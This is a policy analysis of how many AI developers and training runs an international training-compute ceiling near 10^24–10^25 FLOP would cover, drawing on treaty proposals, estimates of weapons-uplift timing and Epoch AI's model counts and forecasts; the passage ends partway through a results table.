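# How many developers and training runs an international ceiling near 10^25 FLOP would cover

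## What a training-compute ceiling is and why fear of weapons sets it low

A training-compute ceiling is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Developers train large models by passing enormous quantities of text, images or other data through a neural network and gradually adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what the network produces. Each adjustment requires arithmetic. A regulator can limit the total amount of arithmetic before the model exists, which is possible for few other properties of a model. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would go further and forbid training above a fixed level.

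A lower ceiling covers more developers, because only a few companies carry out the very largest runs and many more can afford runs a tenth or a hundredth of that size. Some people argue that the ceiling has to be near 10^25 operations or below. They fear that AI models will help people make biological or chemical weapons, and they point out that training a model of any given ability takes less computation each year.

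### Counting computation

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large, a difference of one order of magnitude.

Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI work, performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It calculates that 16 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22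 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. On the same assumptions, a developer would need roughly 1,170 chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and roughly 11,700 to reach 10^26 in the same time.

Proposals also differ in how they count operations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) counts 32-bit operations. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, counts either 16-bit equivalents or the operations actually performed, whichever number is higher. If a 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones, which is how MIRI's draft measures chip capacity, then 10^24 FLOP under Miotti's rule becomes 2 × 10^24 under MIRI's. That difference is small when proposals differ by a factor of a thousand, but it would matter to a company planning a run just under the limit.

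A training run usually means one continuous effort to train a model, whether or not the developer releases it. Scher and colleagues define it more broadly, as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They do so because developers routinely keep training a finished model, a stage known as post-training. A ban that covered only new models would let someone download a published model and continue training it.

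A ceiling prohibits training runs above it, whereas a reporting threshold lets developers go ahead but gives them duties, such as notifying an authority. Writers do not always distinguish the two. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe 10^25 FLOP as an "initial ceiling" in regulatory proposals but explain that crossing it triggers higher scrutiny, which makes it a reporting threshold.

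Arms control treaties have set numerical limits like this before, and Scher and colleagues cite them as precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what navies already had, so the signatories had to scrap dozens of large warships. A compute ceiling at 10^25 FLOP would resemble the naval treaty, because developers passed that level years ago.

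### From weapons uplift to a number

The argument for a low ceiling starts from the claim that a sufficiently capable AI model gives its users weapons uplift, meaning it makes them better able to make a biological or chemical weapon than they would be without it. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the US Senate that such systems were likely within two to three years. Miotti cites this testimony in support of his treaty.

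In 2025 developers began to act as though their models might help people make such weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would give this help to people with basic scientific training. In July OpenAI put ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and other software, in the "High" category for biological and chemical risk in its safety framework. Both companies described the step as a precaution, and neither claimed to have demonstrated uplift.

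Turning these precautions into a FLOP figure requires knowing how much compute the models took to train, and there is little evidence on this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and marks the figure as speculative. Its researchers based the estimate on the model's probable size relative to earlier Anthropic models and gave a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Their list of large models has no estimate for ChatGPT agent.

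Researchers also dispute whether models of that generation gave any uplift. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the steps of building a virus, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the others with only the internet. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group completed the whole sequence, a difference well within chance. With so few people finishing, a trial of that size would probably miss a modest benefit. It also did not test newer models or trained biologists.

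Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, which is the real worry, but they say that no one can confidently predict what a new model will do before its developers train it. They therefore use compute as a proxy. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that evaluators can miss dangers they did not think to look for, whereas a FLOP count is objective and available early.

Epoch AI's research gives an indirect measure of how well training compute tracks general ability. When developers publish no training details, its researchers infer compute from a model's scores on standard tests. They checked the method against models whose compute they knew and found that it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was trained with 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much. So among models of roughly the same period, general ability tracks compute to within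 a factor of a few, which is close enough to tell 10^24 from 10^26 FLOP but much too loose to tell 10^25 from 2 × 10^25. The link is even looser for reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer a question, and Epoch AI's researchers declined to use the method on them.

General ability also differs from the abilities that matter for weapons. Epoch AI's researchers searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none. A ceiling at that level would not affect the specialised tools that biologists use to design proteins or genetic sequences, though some of these tools may be relevant to weapons. The argument for limiting compute is about general-purpose models that can coach a non-expert.

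The ceiling must then lie below the compute used by the first run that gives uplift. If states forbid only larger runs, the dangerous model will already exist, and Scher and colleagues observe that governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Someone might also steal or publish the model's parameters, and no treaty can recall downloaded copies. Nobody knows in advance which run will first give uplift, so a cautious negotiator picks a number well below the best guess. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this uncertainty as a reason for its low figure, along with the algorithmic progress that MIRI expects before any agreement enters into force.

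If Claude Opus 4 did give uplift, a ceiling agreed now would come too late to prevent the first such model, but it could still limit how many follow. Anthropic keeps the parameters of its models on servers it controls and can block dangerous requests. A later developer who reaches the same capability with a tenth of the compute may have no safeguards, or may publish the parameters for anyone to download. Proponents can fairly claim that a low ceiling helps most by restricting such developers, and this depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls.

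### How fast the margin wears away

Scher and colleagues use an estimate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that first appears in a run of C FLOP needs C / 3^t FLOP t years later. It reaches a ceiling of L FLOP when t = log(C/L) / log 3. For uplift that first appears at 10^26 FLOP and a ceiling of 10^25, t is log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. After that, a developer could reach the dangerous capability with a run that the ceiling permits.

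| Compute of the first run that gives uplift | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 10^26 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 10^27 | 4.2 | 6.3 |

Suppose Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to give weapons uplift. On Epoch AI's central estimate of its training compute, by about November 2027 a developer could train a model that gives the same uplift with 10^25 FLOP. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the date is November 2026. A 10^25 ceiling that took two years to negotiate from today would have no margin left on either figure. A 10^24 ceiling would last until late 2029 on the central estimate. This is why people whose concern is weapons tend to propose "10^25 or below", and why the case for going below 10^25 gets stronger each year.

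The threefold rate is an average, and the result is sensitive to it. If the compute requirement halves each year, the step from 10^26 to 10^25 takes 3.3 years; if it falls fivefold each year, the step takes 1.4. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. However, the calculation assumes that a developer working at 10^25 FLOP knows the best methods available. The leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders may lag behind.

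A fixed ceiling also doesn't hold for long by the standards of a treaty. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, keeping a capability that first appeared at 10^26 FLOP out of reach for ten years would require a ceiling about 59,000 (3^10) times lower, near 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. The 16 chips in MIRI's example could do that much training in little more than a day.

Miotti's draft addresses the problem by having states meet at least once a year to review the ceiling, on the understanding that it will need to come down. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training algorithms. They call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no other way to stop the required compute from shrinking until ordinary consumer computers are enough. Better chips make the problem worse, as MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty acknowledges,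 because they let more people afford the same number of FLOP.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also starts from the fact that a limit on compute does not halt AI development, because data and algorithms keep improving. He nonetheless imagines states raising the limit in steps as they become better prepared for the risks. The weapons argument implies that states would instead have to lower it, at least until some defence against engineered pathogens makes uplift less dangerous. Signatories would then be agreeing to a limit that covers more developers with each revision.

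### The levels that proposals name

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the compute limits in eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them name a figure: MIRI's draft, the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, the 2025 plan *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Miotti's earlier treaty draft, from 2023, is a fifth proposal that names one.

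| Proposal | Forbids training above | Monitoring, licensing or regulation above |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023 draft) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft, November 2025) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training of models that predate the agreement | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10^25 FLOP, as Koopmanschap and Barten classify it | none listed |
| Miotti and colleagues (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
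| Aguirre (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The two drafts that set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP forbid different things. Miotti's 2023 text bans the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system above the ceiling, so it would outlaw models that companies already sell. MIRI's draft lets existing models keep running but stops new training above the ceiling, with exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Developers must get approval before starting a training run between 10^22 FLOP and the ceiling. By 2025 Miotti and his co-authors had raised their ban a thousandfold, to 10^27 FLOP, and set a licensing requirement at 10^25.

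MIRI chose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP based partly on existing models. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They wanted a ceiling below the level at which they expect danger with current algorithms, with some room for algorithms to improve. To them, models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous. They are mainly concerned about superintelligence. They describe a halt as "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover" and treat reducing misuse, including biological weapons, as a further benefit. Miotti's 2023 draft likewise targets AI that matches or exceeds humans across the board, though its preamble recognises human misuse as a source of global risk.

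The one remaining entry, at 10^25, comes from Al Ramiah and colleagues. They list biological and chemical weapons alongside cyberattacks, disinformation, economic disruption and loss of human control, but they do not derive the figure from any of these when they discuss thresholds. Koopmanschap, an author of both papers, counts the figure as a strict limit, which is some evidence that the group meant a ban, despite the wording about scrutiny.

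Recent political initiatives don't give a number either. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders asked in September 2026 for common standards and a possible UN institution that would convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The leaders left those thresholds to later negotiation. In October, a group of researchers writing in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* proposed stopping production of chips that can train models, to prevent training significantly beyond today's frontier, which is far above 10^25 FLOP.

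No published proposal appears to set a ceiling near 10^25 FLOP on weapons grounds, so the case for one has to be worked out from its parts. The answer depends most on where uplift first appears. Someone who places it at Claude Opus 4 should, given the threefold rate, want a ceiling closer to the 10^24 FLOP that Miotti and MIRI chose for other reasons. Someone who takes the Hong trial as evidence that mid-2025 models gave novices little help can defend 10^25 or higher for a few more years.

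## How many models have been trained above 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP

A ceiling would apply to future runs, so the best guide to its reach is the number of past runs that would have exceeded it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models probably trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, two of which had estimates above 10^26. There seems to be no published count of models above 10^24 FLOP for any date after 2023, but a rough interpolation gives 100 to 130 as of mid-2025.

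Nearly all counts of models trained above 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP are based on Epoch AI's database. Few developers publish their training compute, so Epoch estimates it for most large models. Whether a model counts as above 10^25 FLOP can depend on the estimation method.

### Estimating compute from a model's size or its chips

The easiest case is a model whose developer has published its size and the amount of training data. Language models process text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. For every token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, so one pass through the network costs about two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token. The rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods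 page of its database, is therefore:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, these published figures give about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times a 10^25 ceiling.

For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule counts only the active parameters. A 405-billion-parameter model that used a tenth of its parameters for each token would need 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same text, so a 10^25 ceiling would permit it. A model's advertised size therefore doesn't show whether its training exceeded the ceiling.

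Epoch AI does not adjust its counts for numerical precision, so they may differ from the number of models a treaty limit would cover. Since 2019, developers have largely moved to formats shorter than 32-bit, and under Miotti's 32-bit counting rule a 10^25 ceiling would allow a 16-bit run of up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Nine of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have estimates below 2 × 10^25, so if their developers trained them in 16-bit, Miotti's rule would take more than a quarter of the list out of scope.

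When a developer has not published the size of the model or its data, the researchers estimate the compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the training time and by each chip's peak speed, then reduce the result because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed. For example, OpenAI reported that it trained the largest version of its image model ImageGPT for roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at 30 per cent utilisation the run used about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

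The assumed utilisation alone can determine whether a run's estimated compute is above or below a ceiling. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 H100s for 100 days in 16-bit precision. At 30 per cent of peak speed the chips perform 7.7 × 10^24 operations, and at 50 per cent they perform 1.3 × 10^25. An outsider who knew the number of chips and days but not the utilisation could not say whether the run exceeded a 10^25 limit. Uncertainty about precision can have a larger effect. Epoch AI's researchers give the example of MedBERT, a small medical language model whose developers trained it on a single V100 for a week. They did not report the precision, which could change the estimate fourfold.

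For some models, the researchers could estimate compute only from the cost of training. For Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, they combined the known training cost with what the cloud company Scaleway charged to rent chips. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they relied on comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. That gave a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and they entered 3.4 × 10^25. The low end is just above 10^25, so it is fairly certain that the model belongs on the list, but its exact figure is uncertain.

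### Estimating compute from test scores

For many leading models there is no usable information about size, data, chips or cost, so Epoch AI's researchers estimate training compute from test scores. For each standard test, they fit an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute they know. They then find the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model in question and take the median across all available tests.

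Better algorithms let newer models reach a given score with less compute, which would distort the estimates. To limit this problem, the researchers fitted their curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, from 2024. They tested the method by leaving out a model whose compute was known, fitting the curves to the others, and comparing the estimate with the true value. These tests produced the average error of 2.2-fold mentioned earlier, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

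| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from test scores (FLOP) | Estimate divided by known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (whole family left out) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (whole family left out) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
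| Llama 3.1 405B (whole family left out) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

Five of the seven tests involved models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and the method wrongly placed two of them, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, above that line. It correctly placed the one larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, above the line in both of its tests. Seven tests are too few to measure a bias, especially when three of them left out the same family, but five of the seven estimates were too high. Epoch AI's researchers expected estimates for later models to be too high as well. They declined to estimate the training compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores because algorithms had improved since the models used to fit the curves, so the true figure was probably lower than such an estimate.

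### The counts at each level

The earliest counts come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which tallied existing models to check its method for forecasting how many would exceed various compute thresholds. It used Epoch AI's list of notable models. A model is notable if it has more than 1,000 citations, cost more than a million dollars to train, has more than a million monthly users, set a new state of the art, or has clear historical significance.

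| Date | Above 10^23 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2021 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2022 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2023 | 54 | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | no count | no count | 24 | 0 |
| April 2025 | no count | no count | about 30 | 2 |
| Mid-2025 | at least 324 (all models, May) | no count | 33, and 22 more possible | 2 |

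The figures up to 2023 are running totals, although Kumar and Manning label only their forecasts as cumulative. They give 54 models above 10^23 FLOP for 2023, but Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that Epoch AI's database contained only 44 notable base models from that year with a known training compute, at any scale. The 54 must therefore include models from earlier years. This means developers released 5 notable models above 10^24 FLOP in 2022 and 11 in 2023, bringing the total to 19 by the end of 2023.

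The first model trained above 10^25 FLOP was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has three others from that year: GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Inflection-2 from the start-up Inflection AI. This matches Kumar and Manning's total of four for the end of 2023. Their figure for the end of 2024, taken from Epoch AI, is 24, which implies 20 new models in a year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* similarly gives an average of roughly two announcements a month during 2024. In April 2025, Epoch AI announced that six more models in two months had brought the total to 30.

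So few models exceed 10^26 FLOP that revising one estimate changes the count a lot. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning cited Epoch AI's estimate that two public models were above this level. One was Grok-3, which xAI had released in February and Epoch AI put at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The mid-2025 list also has two models with figures above 10^26, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic did not release Claude Opus 4 until May, so it cannot have been the second model in April.

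Epoch AI must have revised an estimate in between. The most likely candidate is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the list now puts at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, although a note in the entry for Claude Opus 4 still groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as part of a new generation in scale. The likely range for Claude Opus 4 also extends below 10^26 FLOP, so based on the public evidence in mid-2025, as few as one model could have been above that level.

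### How firm the 33 are

Epoch AI grades each entry on its list by how good the evidence is.

| Evidence | Models | Models with a FLOP figure | Figure no more than 2.2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Low-precision | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| Speculative | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 25 | 12 |

The nine high-precision entries include Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. For most of them, the researchers know the parameter count and the dataset size. Inflection AI announced that it trained Inflection-2 with 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so whether that model exceeds a 10^25 ceiling depends on rounding. Llama 4 Behemoth, also among the nine, was still in training when Epoch AI added it, and its figure of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP is preliminary.

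The low-precision group contains most of the well-known models of 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also includes Inflection-2.5, on judgement. Inflection AI reported that it had trained the model with 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, below 10^25. The researchers nonetheless entered 1.0 × 10^25, because the model outperforms Inflection-2 on a range of tests and they assumed that it had taken at least as much compute. A better model does not have to take more compute than its predecessor, so Inflection-2.5 could reasonably be removed from the list.

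Eight of the ten speculative entries have no compute figure. For these, the researchers reasoned from the developer's resources and the quality of the product. They included GPT-4.1 because it performed better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. They included the video generators Sora (OpenAI), Veo 2 and Veo 3 (both Google) partly because people preferred their output to that of Movie Gen, which Meta trained with slightly under 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 are separate entries, although the researchers think OpenAI built both on an existing base model. If that base was GPT-4o, the list counts one large run more than once.

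The full database uses a separate scale, on which "confident", "likely" and "speculative" records should be accurate within factors of 3, 10 and 31 respectively, 90% of the time. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative record, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the chips and training time. A factor of 31 either way would put GPT-4's compute anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That range is probably too wide, because the grade applies to the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), and the list of 33 puts the model in the low-precision group instead.

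Twelve of the 25 estimates on the list are no more than 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of the average size found in the tests could put any of these twelve models below 10^25. If all twelve estimates were that much too high, the count would fall from 33 to 21. The researchers believe another 22 models, including the video generators Kling and Seedance, are under 10^25 but could not confidently rule them out. If all 22 belonged on the list, the count would be 55.

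Neither extreme is at all likely, because errors in different estimates partly cancel. If the errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, with the spread seen in the seven tests, then Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimated from its scores at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, has a nearly 30 per cent chance of lying below 10^25. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimated at 3.6 × 10^25, the chance is about 6 per cent. The four high-precision models near the line should be less likely to be on the wrong side of it, since most of those estimates did not use test scores.

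The errors do not cancel completely. Developers have trained many more models below 10^25 FLOP than above it, so random errors will move more small models above the line than large models below it. A count based on test scores will therefore probably be slightly too high, which is consistent with the two misplaced models in the tests. But Epoch AI can list only publicly known models, so the count leaves out developers' unreleased runs, which a ceiling would also cover.

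Despite these uncertainties, the evidence supports the claim that dozens of models had been trained above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. It is not good enough to give a more precise count, so it would be a weak basis for a policy that depended on whether the number was 28 or 38.

### Models that no one counts at 10^24

The notability criteria leave out few models at 10^25 FLOP, because anyone who trains a model that large attracts attention and Epoch AI searched specifically for models at that level. It reviewed recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware, the most-downloaded large models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and the main test leaderboards, including two that focus on Chinese models. It then estimated the compute of any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra.

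Counts at lower compute thresholds miss many models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that developers had probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them met the criteria for notability, and only 84 of those had a specific estimate of their training compute. Counting only notable models would have understated the total by a factor of about two, and counting only those with a compute estimate, as Kumar and Manning did, by a factor of nearly four.

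Kumar and Manning's totals seem to miss a larger share of models as a compute level falls behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* reports that developers released more than 40 models of all kinds above 10^23 FLOP in 2023. Kumar and Manning's totals rose by 25 that year, so they included at most five-eighths of the new models. By May 2025, when the frontier had moved on and a 10^23 run was no longer impressive, they included about a quarter of all models at that scale.

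How much of this applies at 10^24 FLOP is uncertain. In mid-2025 the estimate for Grok-3 was 460 times that level, and Epoch AI warns that counts two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier could be too low by a factor of four or more. But a run at 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of dollars in 2025, so one at 10^24 should have cost a few million, which meets the cost criterion. A 10^23 run would have cost a few hundred thousand and would have needed to qualify some other way. The undercount at 10^24 is therefore probably smaller than at 10^23, provided that people outside the company can find out the run's cost.

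No one appears to have published the total number of models above 10^24 FLOP for 2024 or 2025. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their data because new models take months to enter the database, and it was visibly short of smaller models for that year. They found 15 models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023. At least seven models from 2024 also fall in that range: DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3 70B, Yi Lightning and Movie Gen. Adding the 33 models above 10^25 gives at least 55 by mid-2025, without a search for others.

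The true number of models above 10^24 FLOP must be a good deal higher. It can be estimated from the counts above 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, because the middle count would be their geometric mean if the counts fell by the same factor at each step. At the end of 2023, the counts above 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP were 54, 19 and 4. The geometric mean of 54 and 4 is about 15, roughly a quarter below the count of 19. For mid-2025, the outer counts are 324 and 33, whose geometric mean is 103. Correcting for the same shortfall raises the estimate to about 130.

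The range of 100 to 130 is a fairly crude estimate, because it combines a total at 10^23 FLOP that Epoch AI describes as a minimum with a total at 10^25 FLOP that includes ten speculative entries. It is still good enough to show that lowering the ceiling from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, the more cautious level in the MIRI and Miotti drafts, would put three or four times as many existing models above it.

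### What has happened since mid-2025

Epoch AI's page still listed 33 models in autumn 2026, but Epoch AI had clearly stopped adding models about a year earlier. The list omits xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI describes elsewhere as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Including Grok 4 brings the number of models with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP to at least three.

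Surprisingly, Grok 4 still held that position in September 2026. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate someone should have passed 5 × 10^26 FLOP well before then. Developers may have slowed down, or put more of their computing power into running models than training them, but a simpler explanation is that outsiders can no longer tell whether anyone has passed it. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), finds that the makers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, the two numbers needed for the most reliable method of estimating training compute.

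The same survey reports fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, but this is weak evidence that a ceiling's reach had stopped growing. A model can take years to collect 1,000 citations, so counts for recent years are always low at first. When Epoch AI checked a copy of its own database from a year earlier, the apparent decline began in an earlier year, as one would expect if delays in recording models caused it.

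Epoch AI's database grew from just over 3,000 models in September 2025 to more than 3,600 in October 2026, and Epoch AI aims to add major releases within two weeks. In March 2026 DataHub, a data-sharing site, published a copy of the files that has one column for models with an estimate over 10^25 FLOP and another for those that may be over it. But Epoch AI's October 2026 description of the database gives no total at 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26. The most recent dated count at 10^25 is therefore the 33 from mid-2025, and any figure for 2026 has to be a projection.

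## How fast the number of covered models grows

Kumar and Manning, in April 2025, and Epoch AI, in May 2025, both projected that the number of models above any fixed compute level will rise every year, and by more each year than the year before. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, five times the mid-2025 count. Neither projection accounts for a ceiling that developers obey, which would stop the growth, so negotiators can use them mainly to estimate how many future runs a ceiling would prevent.

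### Kumar and Manning's forecast from total compute

Kumar and Manning first project the total compute that the world will use for AI, including the running of finished models. They combine two estimates of its yearly growth. The first is 6.3-fold, the rate at which the training compute of notable models grew from 2017 to 2023. The second is 3.4-fold, from Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Dean multiplied yearly growth in the number of chips (1.35), in their efficiency (1.65) and in the share of them that AI companies use (1.5). Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, which yields 4.1-fold a year.

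They then assign 40 per cent of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to serving users. They set the size of each year's largest run by drawing a random share, between 5 and 50 per cent, of that year's training compute. GPT-3 took 46 per cent of the total in 2020, and Google's Minerva 15 per cent in 2022.

The last step spreads the training compute over models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, models no larger than a fraction m of the year's largest model together used about m^k of the compute, with k between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, runs within one order of magnitude of the largest use 90 per cent of the compute, runs in the next order of magnitude down use 9 per cent, and so on. The simulation draws random models in each order-of-magnitude band until they use up the band's compute, and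 Kumar and Manning repeat the whole process 1,000 times.

When k is 1, every band contains the same number of models, because a band with a tenth of the compute has models a tenth as large. The number per band depends heavily on how much of the year's compute the largest run uses. In Kumar and Manning's worked example, it is 56 if the largest run uses 5 per cent and 5 if it uses half. In the full simulation, the median for the top band is 14 to 16 models a year.

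The number of new models above a fixed line each year is then roughly 15 times the number of orders of magnitude between the line and that year's largest run. At 4.1-fold annual growth, the largest run moves up by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so each year should bring about nine more new models than the last. Kumar and Manning's medians follow this pattern closely, with 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The total number of covered models therefore grows by more each year, but more slowly than exponentially.

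### Epoch AI's forecast from the largest run

Epoch AI first estimates the compute of the largest run by multiplying what a developer spends on chips, the computing speed each dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. At the start of 2025 a leading cluster cost about $3 billion. At $36,000 per H100, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. Running for 100 days at half of peak speed, they perform 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a little less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3.

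In the median scenario, spending grows about threefold a year, computing speed per dollar 1.3-fold and run length about 13 per cent, which together make compute grow about 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's researchers derived the spending trend from the historical growth in compute, so the median scenario extrapolates past compute growth, and the three quantities are not independent evidence for it. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

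The researchers then project the number of notable models released each year, starting from 61 in 2025 and growing by 18 per cent a year. They draw each model's size from the historical distribution, adjusted so that a chosen number of models fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. In the median scenario, only 11 models a year fall within that range in 2030, fewer than Kumar and Manning expect already.

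In the conservative scenario, spending stalls at $30 billion per cluster and only three models a year come near the largest run. In the aggressive one, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030 and 56 models a year come near the largest run. Epoch AI's researchers found their first versions of the scenarios implausible because of the electricity the training would need, so they cut the cost of the largest 2030 cluster by a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by half in the aggressive one. The aggressive scenario still requires 700 gigawatts for training in 2030, while they expect all AI data centres together to have roughly 100 gigawatts.

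### Results for a fixed line

Kumar and Manning give totals for the end of each year. Epoch AI's dates appear to refer to the start of a year, so the table shows them as the end of the previous year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning (90% interval) | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning (90% interval) | Above 10^26, Epoch AI median (conservative to aggressive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | about 10 |
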